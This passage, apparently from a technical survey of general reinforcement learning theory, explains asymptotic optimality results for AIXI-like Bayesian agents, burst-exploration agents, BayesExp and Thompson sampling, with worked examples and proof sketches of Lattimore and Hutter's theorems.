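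These gaps add up to at most 5 over all the steps leading up to an opportunity. The first million steps contain five opportunities, and the gaps over those steps total about 15.5, an average of about 0.000015 per step. The average tends to zero, so the agent is weakly optimal in this environment. But its gap returns to 1/2 at every opportunity, so it is not strongly optimal. Since nothing here is random, it is not optimal in mean either.

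Such an agent can even be weakly optimal in every computable environment. Weakly optimal agents exist under geometric discounting. If one of them is forced to wait at every step on the list, it can treat this restriction as part of a computable environment and still learn to do as well as the restriction allows. When the next listed step is j steps away, the restriction lowers the best achievable value by at most 0.9^j. These losses add up to at most 10 per listed step, which is a vanishing share of the total time.

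Under the discount function γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), an opportunity at step s affects the value long before it arrives. If s is the next opportunity after step t, an agent that never presses has a gap of t/(2s) at step t. The average gap over all steps so far returns to about 1/4 at every opportunity, so an agent with this discount function cannot ignore them, even though they are rare.

Cohen and colleagues prove their lemmas only for strong and weak optimality. A similar result holds for optimality in mean when the opportunities come at fixed steps. Suppose that in μ, where the button never works, an agent has a positive probability of pressing at only finitely many opportunities. Then for some n, it has a probability p > 0 of never pressing at the nth opportunity or any later one. Let ν be the same as μ except that a press at any of those opportunities gives a reward of 1 at every step from then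 on. In ν, the agent has the same probability p of never pressing at those opportunities, and if it never does, it gets at most 1/2 per step instead of 1. Its expected gap from the optimal value is therefore at least p/2 at every opportunity from the nth onward, so the gap does not tend to zero.

The result can fail if the opportunities come at random. Suppose that, for each k, a light comes on before one randomly chosen step in the block from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1, and pressing at that step gives a reward of 1 forever. The chance that a given step is an opportunity shrinks towards zero as k grows. Under γ = 0.9, an agent that never presses has an expected gap of at most about 5/2^k in block k, so it is optimal in mean in this environment. It is not strongly optimal, because on every run the light comes on infinitely often and the gap is 1/2 each time.

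### Why a Bayesian agent stops

An agent that maximises expected reward under a Bayesian mixture presses the button only while the chance of success is high enough to justify giving up the reward for waiting. Cohen and colleagues work through an example with γ = 0.9 and steps numbered from 0. Waiting gives a reward of 1/2, while pressing gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onward. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to pressing never giving a reward. It divides the other half among the possible values of i, giving 1/4 to i = 0, 1/12 to i = 1, 1/24 to i = 2 and in general 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)).

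At step 0, an agent that plans never to press expects a value of 0.5. Suppose it instead presses once and returns to waiting if that fails. With probability 1/4 the button works and the agent gets 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one reward and then gets 1/2 forever, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

Suppose the agent presses at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every i up to 100. The probability that the button never works rises to 102/103, which leaves 1/103 for all later values of i combined. The agent learns nothing by waiting, so these probabilities stay the same until it presses again. If it did press again, its expected value at that step would be at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455. Waiting forever gives 0.5, so the agent never presses again. If the button does start to work at step 101, the agent's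 gap is 1/2 at every step from then on.

Exploration can end much earlier than step 100. After a failed press at step s, the chance that the button will ever work is 1/(s + 3). From s = 8 onward this is at most 1/11, the threshold below which the agent in the earlier left-or-right example never tried going right. A Bayes-optimal agent in this example therefore makes at most nine failed presses. With γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to 1/101, so the agent may explore for longer before it stops.

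With γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), the same agent would never stop exploring, because the reward lost by a single press shrinks towards zero. Once the agent's age has slightly more than doubled since its last failed press, another press raises its expected reward. To defeat Bayesian agents with any computable discount function, an environment has to make exploration lose more reward as the agent looks further ahead.

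According to Lattimore and Hutter, Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a static prior, such as AIXI, is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. A static prior is fixed at the start and changes only by Bayes' rule. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment μ with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2. The exploratory action at step t gives no reward and leads to a further stretch without reward, long enough that at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight lies beyond it. At t = 100, this takes 44 steps with γ = 0.9 and 9,900 steps with γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)).

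Suppose a Bayesian agent explored infinitely often in μ. Each time it explored, its true value would be at most 1/t. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its estimate of that value would also approach zero at those times. But μ is deterministic and fits everything the agent has seen, so the agent's belief in μ never falls below the initial weight w(μ). In μ the agent could get 1/2 by always taking the safe action, so its estimate of the best available value is always at least w(μ)/2. This contradicts the estimate approaching zero, so the agent must eventually stop exploring.

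The unlocking argument completes the proof. Another computable environment behaves like μ until after the agent has stopped exploring, and from then on rewards exploration. The agent never discovers this, so its gap stays at 1/2 forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that the expected gain from more exploration does not justify it.

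The theorem holds for every prior, and a bad prior can prevent exploration from the start. Leike constructs a "dogmatic prior" around any computable policy. For each environment, the construction adds a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after any deviation. The prior puts nearly all its weight on these copies. While the agent follows the policy, its observations can't distinguish a copy from its original, so the copies keep their weight. The agent therefore never deviates while the policy's expected value stays above a small threshold. The copies resemble unlocking environments, except that deviation leads to a permanent punishment instead of a permanent reward.

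It is debatable whether stopping exploration is a flaw. Lattimore and Hutter found the theorem somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and reward in a principled way. Orseau maintains in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) that AIXI's behaviour is still the most rational, even though it can be suboptimal. Cohen and colleagues also consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

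Maximizing expected reward and asymptotic optimality differ in how much weight they give an unlikely environment. After the failed press at step 100, another press would gain the agent at most 0.5 with probability 1/103, or about 0.005 in expectation, and would lose it about 0.05, so the agent is right to stop by its own beliefs. Asymptotic optimality requires it to succeed even in the environments to which it assigns the remaining 1/103 probability, and an agent can do so only by exploring more than its beliefs justify.

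## Why no deterministic agent is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, whatever the computable discount function. This theorem is the first part of their main negative result and formalizes the conflict between exploration and strong optimality.

Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function from histories to actions, which gives exactly one action for each history, so the theorem covers only deterministic agents. It covers all of them, including those that no computer could run. The only extra condition on the discount function is that a program can compute its weights.

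### The proof

The proof assumes that a strongly optimal policy exists and derives a contradiction from two environments, μ and ν. Both offer two actions, "up" and "down", and the agent observes only its reward. In μ, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the best policy is to go up forever, which has a value of 1/2.

A single down action may lose the agent very little reward, so the proof uses longer sequences. A "dig" starting at step t is the shortest unbroken series of down actions from t onward that accounts for more than a quarter of the weight remaining at t. With γ = 0.9, two steps account for 19% of that weight and three account for 27.1%, so a dig is three down actions in a row.

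1. When an agent in μ is about to dig, it will earn nothing on more than a quarter of the remaining weight and at most 1/2 on the rest. Its value is therefore at most 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and its gap is at least 1/8.
2. A strongly optimal agent can have a gap that large only finitely often. There is therefore a step T from which on the agent never starts a dig in μ.
3. Let ν be an unlocking environment that is identical to μ before step T. From T on, up still pays 1/2, and down still pays 0 until the agent completes a dig that began at T or later. The last action of that dig pays 1, and so does every down action after it.
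4. The agent produces the same history in ν as in μ. It starts with an empty history in both, so it takes the same first action and gets the same reward. The same reasoning applies at each later step, because the rewards differ only once the agent completes a dig, and it never does.
5. In ν, an agent that goes down forever from some step after T earns nothing until the last action of its dig, and 1 from then on. The unpaid steps carry at most a quarter of the weight, or the dig would have ended sooner. This plan is therefore worth at least 3/4, while the strongly optimal agent gets at most 1/2. Its gap is at least 1/4 at every step from T on, which contradicts strong optimality.

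With γ = 0.9, an agent that begins a dig in μ has a value of at most 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.3645, compared with 0.5 for going up. In ν, a dig has only two steps without reward and the third gives a reward of 1, so digging has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that never digs therefore falls short of the optimal value in ν by at least 0.31.

The proof works for any threshold p between 0 and 1/2, not just a quarter. If a dig has to carry more than a share p of the remaining weight, an agent loses at least p/2 by starting one in μ and at least 1/2 − p by never digging in ν. Both losses are positive for every p in that range.

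The agent fails even though it could recover from all its mistakes, so the argument doesn't depend on traps. With γ = 0.9, an agent in μ can return to the best policy after losing three rewards of 1/2, and an agent in ν can start a dig at any time.

### How long a dig has to be

For γ = 0.9, a simpler proof using single down actions would work, as in the example of the button that might start to work. That proof fails when the horizon grows, because the value lost to an isolated mistake tends to zero. An agent could go down occasionally forever, remain strongly optimal in μ, and discover any environment that a single down action unlocks. A counterexample must therefore require more down actions as the horizon grows, and the definition of a dig ensures this.

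| Steps in a dig that starts at | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ_t = 0.9^t | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t | about 6 | about 58 | about 576 |
| γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) | 34 | 3,334 | 333,334 |

Under the last discount function, a dig that starts at step 10,000 lasts a third as many steps as the agent has already taken. The dig lowers the value in μ to at most 0.375 and is worth 0.75 in ν. These numbers are almost the same as for γ = 0.9, although the dig is more than a thousand times as long.

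### Why ν is computable even if the agent is not

The contradiction requires ν to be computable, since the agent only has to succeed in computable environments. A program for ν needs the reward rule of μ, a way to calculate the length of a dig, and the number T, which is the only one of the three that depends on the agent.

If the policy is uncomputable, there may be no way to work out T from a description of it. But as with the button, the class contains an environment for every possible T, and we can list these as ν_1, ν_2, ν_3, ... before choosing an agent. A deterministic agent that is strongly optimal in μ stops digging at some point, so it fails in every ν_T with T at or after that point, which is all but finitely many environments on the list.

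The second part of the theorem, by contrast, uses an environment that predicts the agent's actions, so it applies only to computable agents.

The condition on the discount function is meant to let a program calculate the length of a dig. Computable weights are not quite enough for this, because the program also needs the sum of all future weights, and an infinite list of computable numbers can have an uncomputable sum. This causes no difficulty for geometric discounting and the other functions in common use.

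Lattimore and Hutter think that strongly optimal policies probably exist for some uncomputable discount functions, but they expect such functions to be pathological and unrealistic. Such a policy might be possible if the horizon grew faster than any computable function, because an uncomputable agent could then explore for longer than any computable environment could require and still use up only a negligible share of its remaining discount weight.

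Hutter suggested the discount weights 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs t, because they might have good theoretical properties. No program can compute K(t) for every t, so these weights are uncomputable and the proof does not apply to them. Lattimore and Hutter list extending their theorem to more discount functions as an open problem.

### Having to stop and having to continue

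Published papers seem to contradict each other on whether a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring. Lattimore and Hutter write that it must, and they call this the key insight behind their theorem. But the "Try Everything" lemma, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020, implies that it must explore forever. Leike and colleagues had already written in 2017 that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for a whole effective horizon.

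A strongly optimal deterministic agent would have to stop digging because of μ and keep digging because of the environments ν_T. No agent can do both, so no deterministic agent is strongly optimal.

Only the second claim holds for randomised agents. The lemma applies to them in μ because no reward there exceeds 1/2, so the No Heaven assumption holds. The claim that they must stop depends on step 1 of the proof, which need not hold for randomised agents.

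If the horizon grows, even a deterministic agent can keep exploring forever in short trials. The proof shows only that it must stop running trials that carry a fixed share of its remaining weight.

### Where the proof fails for randomised agents

The bound in Step 1, that an agent about to dig has a value of at most 3/8 in μ, relies on the agent being deterministic. A deterministic agent's future in μ is already certain, so its value includes the losses from the coming dig. A randomised agent's value is an average over everything it might do next, so an unlikely dig hardly lowers it, even when the agent goes on to dig.

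A simple randomised agent shows that this is enough to make the proof fail. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose that at each step t the agent independently goes down with probability t^(−1/3) and otherwise goes up. If it ever receives a reward of 1, it goes down forever.

In μ, this agent's gap at step t is at most t^(−1/3)/2, which is 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.005 at step 1,000,000. The gap tends to zero, so the agent is strongly optimal there. But it also digs infinitely often. The probability that it goes down at steps t, t+1 and t+2 is at least 1/(t+2). If we divide time into separate blocks of three steps, these probabilities sum to infinity, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many blocks are digs.

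The agent therefore unlocks every ν_T with probability 1 and is optimal from then on. In ν_1000, it has nearly a 50% chance of unlocking the environment by step 2,000. It is strongly optimal in μ and in every environment on the list, while each deterministic agent fails to be strongly optimal in at least one of them.

The exploration probability must not fall too fast. If the agent went down with probability 1/t, its chance of ever completing a dig after step 1,000 would be about one in two million. The agent must also make a separate random choice at each step. If it always finished a dig it had started, it would fail for the same reason as the bandit agent that always repeats its random pull of the worse arm.

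This method also depends on digs staying short. Under γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), a dig takes about t/3 steps, and an agent with a shrinking probability of going down would complete only finitely many digs. Cohen and colleagues proved that a randomised agent with a bounded horizon is strongly optimal in all computable environments. They tentatively suspect that an unbounded horizon makes strong optimality impossible.

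Whether the simple agent is strongly optimal depends on whether its random choices are made in advance. Suppose someone draws all its random numbers before it starts and gives them to it as a table. In μ, the agent with the table takes the same actions and earns the same rewards as it would with fresh random numbers. But it is deterministic, and its gap is at least 0.1355 whenever a dig is about to begin. With probability 1, the table contains infinitely many digs, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

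The theorem also applies to an agent that takes its "random" numbers from an ordinary computer program with a fixed starting value, because such an agent is deterministic.

Strong optimality therefore does not measure how much reward an agent loses. Suppose a deterministic agent digs at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, goes up otherwise, and goes down forever once it has received a reward of 1. By the end of its dig at step 1,000,000, it has gone down 18 times in μ and lost 9 units of reward. By then, the simple randomised agent has gone down about 15,000 times on average and lost about 7,500 units. But only the randomised agent is strongly optimal, because its losses are spread thinly over time and no large loss is ever predictable from the history.

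### The scope of the theorem

Lattimore and Hutter write in their abstract that "no agent" can satisfy the strong criterion, but this is true only under their definition of a policy. Leike stresses that the theorem holds only for deterministic policies. Leike and colleagues described the randomised case as an open question in 2016, and it remained open until Cohen and colleagues found a strongly optimal randomised agent in 2019. Catt (2022) states both results in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writing that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal but a stochastic one can.

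For deterministic agents, the theorem extends to any larger class of environments, because the larger class still contains μ and the environments ν_T. One such class is the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones. In a stochastic environment, a deterministic agent could use noise in its observations, such as flicker in a camera image, to make random choices, but this would not help it in μ or ν_T, which contain no noise.

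Lattimore and Hutter add that their negative results still hold with infinitely many actions and observations, as long as one can list them. The results also hold without discounting when only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1 are considered.

Because μ and ν_T are deterministic, the theorem also implies that an agent must be randomised to be optimal in mean in all computable environments.

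Weak optimality is easier to achieve. The agent that digs at time steps that are powers of ten unlocks every ν_T, and it digs less and less often in μ. Each dig adds at most 1.5 to the sum of its gaps, so its average gap over the first million steps is at most 0.000009.

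## Weak optimality and its dependence on the horizon

An agent that digs at powers of ten does well in every ν_T because those environments all reward the same behaviour. In other computable environments, any sequence of actions could be the profitable one, so a weakly optimal agent needs a general way to search for it and to act on what it finds. Lattimore and Hutter constructed such an agent for deterministic environments under geometric discounting. They also proved that no deterministic agent is weakly optimal under γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), so whether a deterministic agent can be weakly optimal depends on the horizon.

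### An agent that explores in bursts

The agent uses a fixed list μ_1, μ_2, μ_3, … of all deterministic computable environments. For simplicity, suppose it has two actions. At step n it does the following:

1. It takes as its model the first environment on the list that fits the history, meaning that the environment would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far.
2. With probability 1/n, it starts a burst of exploration that lasts log n steps.
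3. If a burst is under way, it chooses its action by tossing a fair coin. Otherwise it takes the action that is optimal in its model.

No program can carry out the first step in general, so this agent, like AIXI, is incomputable. If the list is ordered from simple to complex, the model is the simplest environment that fits. Lattimore and Hutter expect that the agent would then be quite similar to AIXI, except that it never stops exploring.

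The agent explores for only a small fraction of its steps. In the first million steps, the expected number of bursts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … ≈ 14. Their expected total length is the sum of (ln n)/n, which is about (ln 1,000,000)²/2 ≈ 95 steps, or roughly one step in 10,000. But the bursts never stop. For any n, there is a 50% chance that at least one starts between steps n + 1 and 2n.

### Why the agent is weakly optimal

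Lattimore and Hutter prove (Theorem 11) that under geometric discounting this agent is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment, with probability 1 over its coin tosses. Let μ be the true environment. The proof has four stages.

First, the agent settles on some model ν after finitely many changes. An environment that has made one wrong prediction never fits the history again, so the agent only moves down the list, and it never moves past μ because μ always fits. The model ν need not be μ, since it may still be wrong about things the agent has never tried.

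Second, if ν were a bad guide on average, a burst would start at a bad moment infinitely often. Consider the policy that is optimal in ν, and suppose the running average of its gap in μ does not tend to zero but keeps returning to about some ε > 0. Call a step a bad moment if, from the history at that step, this policy falls short of the optimal value in μ by at least ε/4. (The published proof uses the agent's own gap here. But the agent's own gap can be large merely because a burst is about to begin, even if the model is perfect.)

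For infinitely many n, the average over the first n steps exceeds ε/2. More than a share ε/4 of those steps must then be bad moments, or the average would be smaller. A burst starts at step t with probability 1/t, which is at least 1/n for each of these steps, so together they add at least ε/4 to the expected number of bursts that start at bad moments. We can pick a sequence of such n, each so much larger than the last that at least half of this contribution comes from steps after the previous n, so the expected number is infinite. Paul Lévy's extension of the second Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that bursts start at bad moments infinitely often. The extension is needed because which moments are bad depends on earlier coin tosses, and it applies because the agent decides whether to start a burst independently of everything that came before.

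Third, one of these bursts would refute the model. Let h be the number of steps that carry all but a fraction ε/10 of the remaining discount weight. Under geometric discounting, h is the same at every time step. At a bad moment, ν must make a wrong prediction within the next h steps, along either the actions optimal in μ or those optimal in ν. If its predictions were correct along both, each policy's value in ν would be within ε/10 of its value in μ. The best policy in ν would then be at most ε/5 short of the best in μ, so the moment would not be bad.

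The published lemma considers only the actions that are optimal in μ. That is not quite enough, because a model can also overestimate the value of the plan that is optimal under that model. It might predict a reward of 1 for an action that gives 0, and the agent would never discover this by taking the actions that are optimal in μ. The gap is easy to fill, since a burst of actions chosen by coin toss is as likely to follow one plan as the other.

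A burst of at least h steps follows any particular plan for its first h steps with probability 2^(−h). Since log n grows without limit, all but finitely many bursts last at least h steps. Infinitely many of these start at bad moments, so with probability 1 at least one follows a plan that exposes ν's error. But ν fits the history forever, since the agent settled on it. This contradiction shows that the average gap of the model's optimal policy tends to zero.

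Fourth, the share of time taken up by bursts tends to zero. If no burst is under way and none will start within the next h steps, the agent follows its model's policy for at least h steps. Its value then differs from that policy's value by at most the small weight on later steps. Among the first n steps, the expected number that fail this condition is about h·ln n + (ln n)²/2. With h = 22, this is a little over 400 in the first million. The expected number divided by n tends to zero, and by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, applied at n = 2, 4, 8 and so on, the actual share also tends to zero with probability 1. The agent's own average gap therefore tends to zero as well.

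The second stage also shows why this agent is only weakly optimal. If the bad moments come only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the bursts may miss nearly all of them. In the same way, an agent that presses a button with probability 1/t can miss the rare steps at which the button works.

### How slowly it learns

The theorem gives no learning rate, and the agent can learn extremely slowly. Suppose that γ = 0.9, and that waiting gives a reward of 0.01 while pressing a button gives nothing until the 22nd press in a row. That press and every later step give 1, whatever the agent does afterwards. Before the first press, pressing 22 times in a row is worth 0.9^21 ≈ 0.11, so an agent that always waits falls short by about 0.1.

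As long as the agent's model predicts that the button never works, only a burst of at least about 22 steps can correct it. Bursts first reach that length near step e^22, or about 3.6 billion. Even then, 22 coin tosses all come up "press" only about once in 4 million attempts. Later bursts are longer, so a run of 22 presses can start at more points in each, but these bursts are also rarer. The expected number of successful bursts reaches 1 only near step e^4100, a number with almost 1,800 digits.

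### Why it explores in bursts

If the agent instead explored one step at a time, with probability 1/n at step n, and otherwise followed its model, it would have the same problem as the earlier randomised agent that went down with probability 1/t. It would almost certainly never complete a three-step dig late in its life, so it would miss the higher reward in an environment ν_T with a large T.

Lattimore and Hutter write that the bursts are required for optimality, which is true if the agent begins exploring with probability only 1/n. If the horizon is bounded, an agent could instead explore single steps more often, for example with probability 1/ln n. For any fixed m, the probabilities (1/ln n)^m have an infinite sum, so runs of m exploratory steps keep occurring, and the proof works much as before. But this agent would take about 79,000 exploratory steps in the first million, compared with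 95 for the agent that explores in bursts.

### Removing the randomness

The burst agent keeps its guarantee even if its random numbers are drawn in advance, unlike the strongly optimal agent in the previous section. The proof already counts the full loss from every upcoming burst, as though the agent knew when each would happen.

It follows that a deterministic weakly optimal agent exists. If a table fixes all the agent's future bursts and coin tosses in advance, the agent becomes deterministic. For each deterministic computable environment, the tables with which the agent fails have a total probability of zero. There are only countably many such environments, so the tables that fail in at least one of them also have a total probability of zero. Almost every table therefore works in all of them.

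Lattimore and Hutter use Martin-Löf randomness to say which tables work. An infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every statistical test that a program could apply. Each test is a program that lists a set of finite strings for each k. A sequence drawn at random must begin with one of the strings listed for k with probability at most 2^(−k). A sequence fails the test if, for every k, it begins with one of the strings listed for that k. For example, a Martin-Löf random sequence of fair coin tosses has equal shares of heads and tails in the limit and contains every finite pattern infinitely often.

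The deterministic agent uses one such sequence to decide when bursts start and another to choose the actions within them. No program can produce either sequence. Lattimore and Hutter call the proof somewhat delicate and warn that it may not extend nicely to stochastic environments.

### When exploring takes as long as the agent has lived

The burst agent succeeds because a useful experiment takes a fixed number of steps, so experiments can become a negligible fraction of all its steps. This is no longer possible under γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), because half of the remaining weight at step t lies within the next t steps, so an agent may have to explore from t to 2t to find out whether a plan is worthwhile. In the third part of their negative theorem, Theorem 8, Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments under this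 discount function. Like their proof about strong optimality, this proof also covers uncomputable policies.

Let μ be an environment in which going up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going down always gives 1/4, so the optimal value is 1/2. A long trial is a period in which the agent goes down at every step from t to 2t.

1. Suppose a policy starts a long trial at step s in μ. At every step from s to 3s/2, at least a quarter of the remaining weight still lies within the trial, so the gap is at least 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
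2. These steps make up a quarter of all the steps up to 2s. By the end of the trial, the average gap over the agent's whole life is therefore at least 1/64. Adding the smaller gaps before step s and after step 3s/2 brings it to about 1/16.
3. If the policy ran infinitely many long trials, the average gap would return to this level infinitely often. A weakly optimal policy therefore runs only finitely many in μ. Let T be a step after the start of the last one.
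4. Let ν be identical to μ until the agent completes a long trial that started at T or later. After that, going down gives a reward of 1.
5. The policy never completes such a trial, so it produces the same history in ν as in μ, and its value is at most 1/2. Going down forever from step t would give 1/4 for about half of the remaining weight and 1 for the other half, which is worth about 5/8. The gap is therefore at least about 1/8 at every step from T on, and so is the average gap in the limit.

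The printed definition of ν swaps the rewards for up and down before the agent unlocks the higher reward. Under that definition, going up would give 1/4 from step T on, so the policy could notice the change and step 5 would fail. The proof works only with the version above, in which up still gives 1/2 and down still gives 1/4. The exact value of going down forever is slightly below 5/8, because a trial from t to 2t contains t + 1 steps. At t = 1,000 it is 0.6248, and it approaches 5/8 as t grows.

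This argument works only if going down gives some reward during the trial. If it gave 0, going down would have half the weight at 0 and half at 1, for a value of 1/2, which is no better than going up.

Leaving more time between trials does not help. Suppose an agent starts trials at steps 1,000, 1,000,000, 1,000,000,000 and so on, each as long as the agent's entire past. Its average gap falls almost to zero between trials, but each new trial raises it back to about 1/16.

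Lattimore and Hutter believed the result would hold for any computable discount function whose horizon is at least a fixed fraction of t infinitely often, but expected the proof to be messy. Lattimore gave the proof in his 2013 doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*. As Leike states the theorem, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments if, for some ε, the ratio H_t(ε)/t does not tend to zero.

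This rules out every discount function of the form γ_t = t^(−β) with β > 1. For these functions, H_t(ε) is approximately (ε^(−1/(β−1)) − 1)·t. Even with β = 11, where 90% of the remaining weight lies within the next 0.26t steps, the horizon is still proportional to t. The human planning horizon that Hutter suggested is also proportional to t, so it is ruled out too.

This theorem, too, covers only deterministic policies, so it leaves open whether a randomised policy can be weakly optimal when the horizon grows in proportion to age. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean under any discount function, but optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality.

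### BayesExp: exploring for information

Some discount functions, such as γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, have horizons that are unbounded but grow more slowly than t. The horizon of this one grows like √t. The burst agent fails for such functions because it relies on coin tosses to find the right plan. At step 10,000, 90% of the remaining weight lies within the next 466 steps, and 466 coin tosses match a given plan with a probability of about 10^(−140). Lattimore and Hutter expected their theorem to extend only to horizons that grow no faster than log t.

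The burst agent also depends on environments being deterministic. In a stochastic environment, a single surprising observation does not refute a model, so "the first environment that fits" no longer identifies a specific environment.

Lattimore's thesis solves both problems with an agent called BayesExp. It keeps a Bayesian mixture over all the environments in the class and chooses its experiments by how much it expects to learn from them. It uses a threshold ε_t that slowly falls to zero. At step t it works as follows:

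1. It computes the largest expected information gain that any policy could achieve over the next H_t(ε_t) steps.
2. If that is more than ε_t, it follows the policy that achieves it for all H_t(ε_t) steps.
3. Otherwise it takes one step of the policy that maximises expected reward under the mixture, as AIXI would, and then checks again.

In noisy environments, it matters that the agent seeks information and not just surprise. Leike notes that an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise, such as the tosses of a fair coin. If the agent already knows that the coin is fair, each toss is still unpredictable, but the information gain is zero because the toss doesn't change the agent's beliefs about its environment.

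When BayesExp is not exploring, it acts well because its predictions are accurate for every policy it could follow. A policy's expected information gain is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each environment's predictions and the mixture's, weighted by the current beliefs w_t. The true environment μ contributes one term to this average, so if no policy's expected gain exceeds ε_t, the divergence between μ and the mixture is at most ε_t/w_t(μ) for every policy. With probability 1, w_t(μ) stays above some positive number, so this bound tends to zero as ε_t does. The mixture's estimate of every policy's value is then nearly right, and the policy with the highest estimate is nearly optimal. A plain Bayesian agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only for the policy it follows.

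The other half of the argument is that exploration becomes rare. Cohen and colleagues explain that when the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain. For example, a prior that gives the i-th environment on a list a weight of 2^(−i) has an entropy of 2 bits, so the agent cannot expect to gain more than 2 bits over its whole life. Each exploration phase that starts by step t has an expected gain of more than ε_t, so the agent expects fewer than 2/ε_t such phases. If the horizon does not shrink over time, each phase lasts at most H_t(ε_t) steps, so the expected total is at most 2·H_t(ε_t)/ε_t steps.

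These expectations are taken under the agent's own beliefs. In the true environment μ, the expected number can be larger by at most the constant factor 1/w(μ). Exploration takes up a vanishing share of the time if H_t(ε_t)/ε_t grows more slowly than t. Leike states the theorem with exactly this condition and the requirement that the horizon never shrinks.

If H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every fixed ε, some threshold ε_t falls slowly enough to meet the condition. The threshold ε_t = t^(−1/4) works for two of the three discount functions in the table, which uses the prior with 2 bits of entropy.

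| | Length of an exploration phase at t = 1,000,000 | Limit on the share of exploratory steps by t = 1,000,000 | The same limit by t = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ_t = 0.9^t | 33 steps | 0.2% | 0.00001% |
| γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t | about 6,900 steps | 44% | 2.8% |
| γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) | about 31 million steps | none | none |

For the last function, a single phase takes about 31 times as long as the agent has been running. Choosing another threshold would not help, because H_t(ε)/ε is proportional to t even when ε is fixed.

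Even when BayesExp is not exploring, the prospect of exploring soon can lower its value. The loss can be noticeable only if there is a fair chance that an exploration phase starts soon, which cannot happen too often because there is only a limited amount of information to gain.

Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, work out this argument for finite classes, where they can also say how many mistakes the agent makes. Their version of BayesExp differs in detail. It explores when the optimal policy of some plausible environment would make that environment's predictions differ clearly from the mixture's. It discards an environment once its accumulated disagreement with the mixture is too large. For K environments and geometric discounting, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the number of steps with a gap above ε is at most

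416 · K · d/ε² · ln(4K/δ²)

where d ≈ ln(12/ε)/ln(1/γ) is the length of an exploration phase and the gap is normalised to lie between 0 and 1.

For ten environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to roughly 185 million steps. The large constant comes from the proof, and the algorithm never uses it. The agent can do much better when the environments are easy to tell apart. But Lattimore and Hutter construct classes in which every algorithm needs as many steps, up to a logarithmic factor, so little improvement is possible in the worst case. Since the bound is proportional to K, it gives no finite guarantee for infinite classes such as the computable environments, where only the asymptotic theorem applies.

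### What has become of the 2011 questions

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper listed as an open problem exactly which discount functions allow a weakly optimal policy in the class of computable environments. Lattimore's two theorems nearly settle this for deterministic policies. If H_t(ε)/t fails to tend to zero for some ε, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. If the ratio tends to zero for every ε and the horizon never shrinks, BayesExp is weakly optimal, and it can be made deterministic because neither of the policies it switches between needs to randomise. The theorems do not cover discount functions for which the ratio tends to zero for every ε but the horizon sometimes shrinks.

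BayesExp also settles the question of stochastic environments, which Lattimore and Hutter had hoped to settle by adapting the burst agent. It largely confirms another of their conjectures, that adding exploration would make AIXI weakly optimal, although it adds a search for information rather than the random bursts they had in mind. For bounded horizons, the strongly optimal agent of Cohen and colleagues also settles the stochastic case.

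Uncomputable discount functions, such as Hutter's 2^(−K(t)), remain outside these results.

The theorems also do not determine which discount function an agent should have. Lattimore and Hutter call choosing one a major philosophical challenge, and their results make it harder to treat the choice as a technical detail. Dropping discounting and capping the total reward at 1 would avoid the choice, but the theorem about the burst agent does not hold in that setting.

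## Optimality in mean: Thompson sampling

In 2016 Leike and colleagues proved that an agent using Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, including the class of all computable stochastic ones. This holds for any discount function, however fast the horizon grows, whereas BayesExp is weakly optimal only if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

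### Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for what are now called bandits. For general environments, the agent repeats the following steps:

1. It draws an environment ρ from its posterior, so each environment's chance of being drawn equals its current weight.
2. It follows the policy that is optimal in ρ for one effective horizon, H_t(ε_t) steps, and then draws again.

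In the published version, ε_t falls slowly to zero. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each draw lasts 22 steps.

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI looks for the policy that does best on average across environments. Thompson sampling instead averages over optimal policies, as Leike and colleagues put it in 2017. In the earlier left-or-right choice with γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent that assigns only a 5% chance to right being better goes left forever. A Thompson sampling agent goes right with probability 5% at each draw until it has tried right, which takes 20 draws on average.

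### Why the expected gap tends to zero

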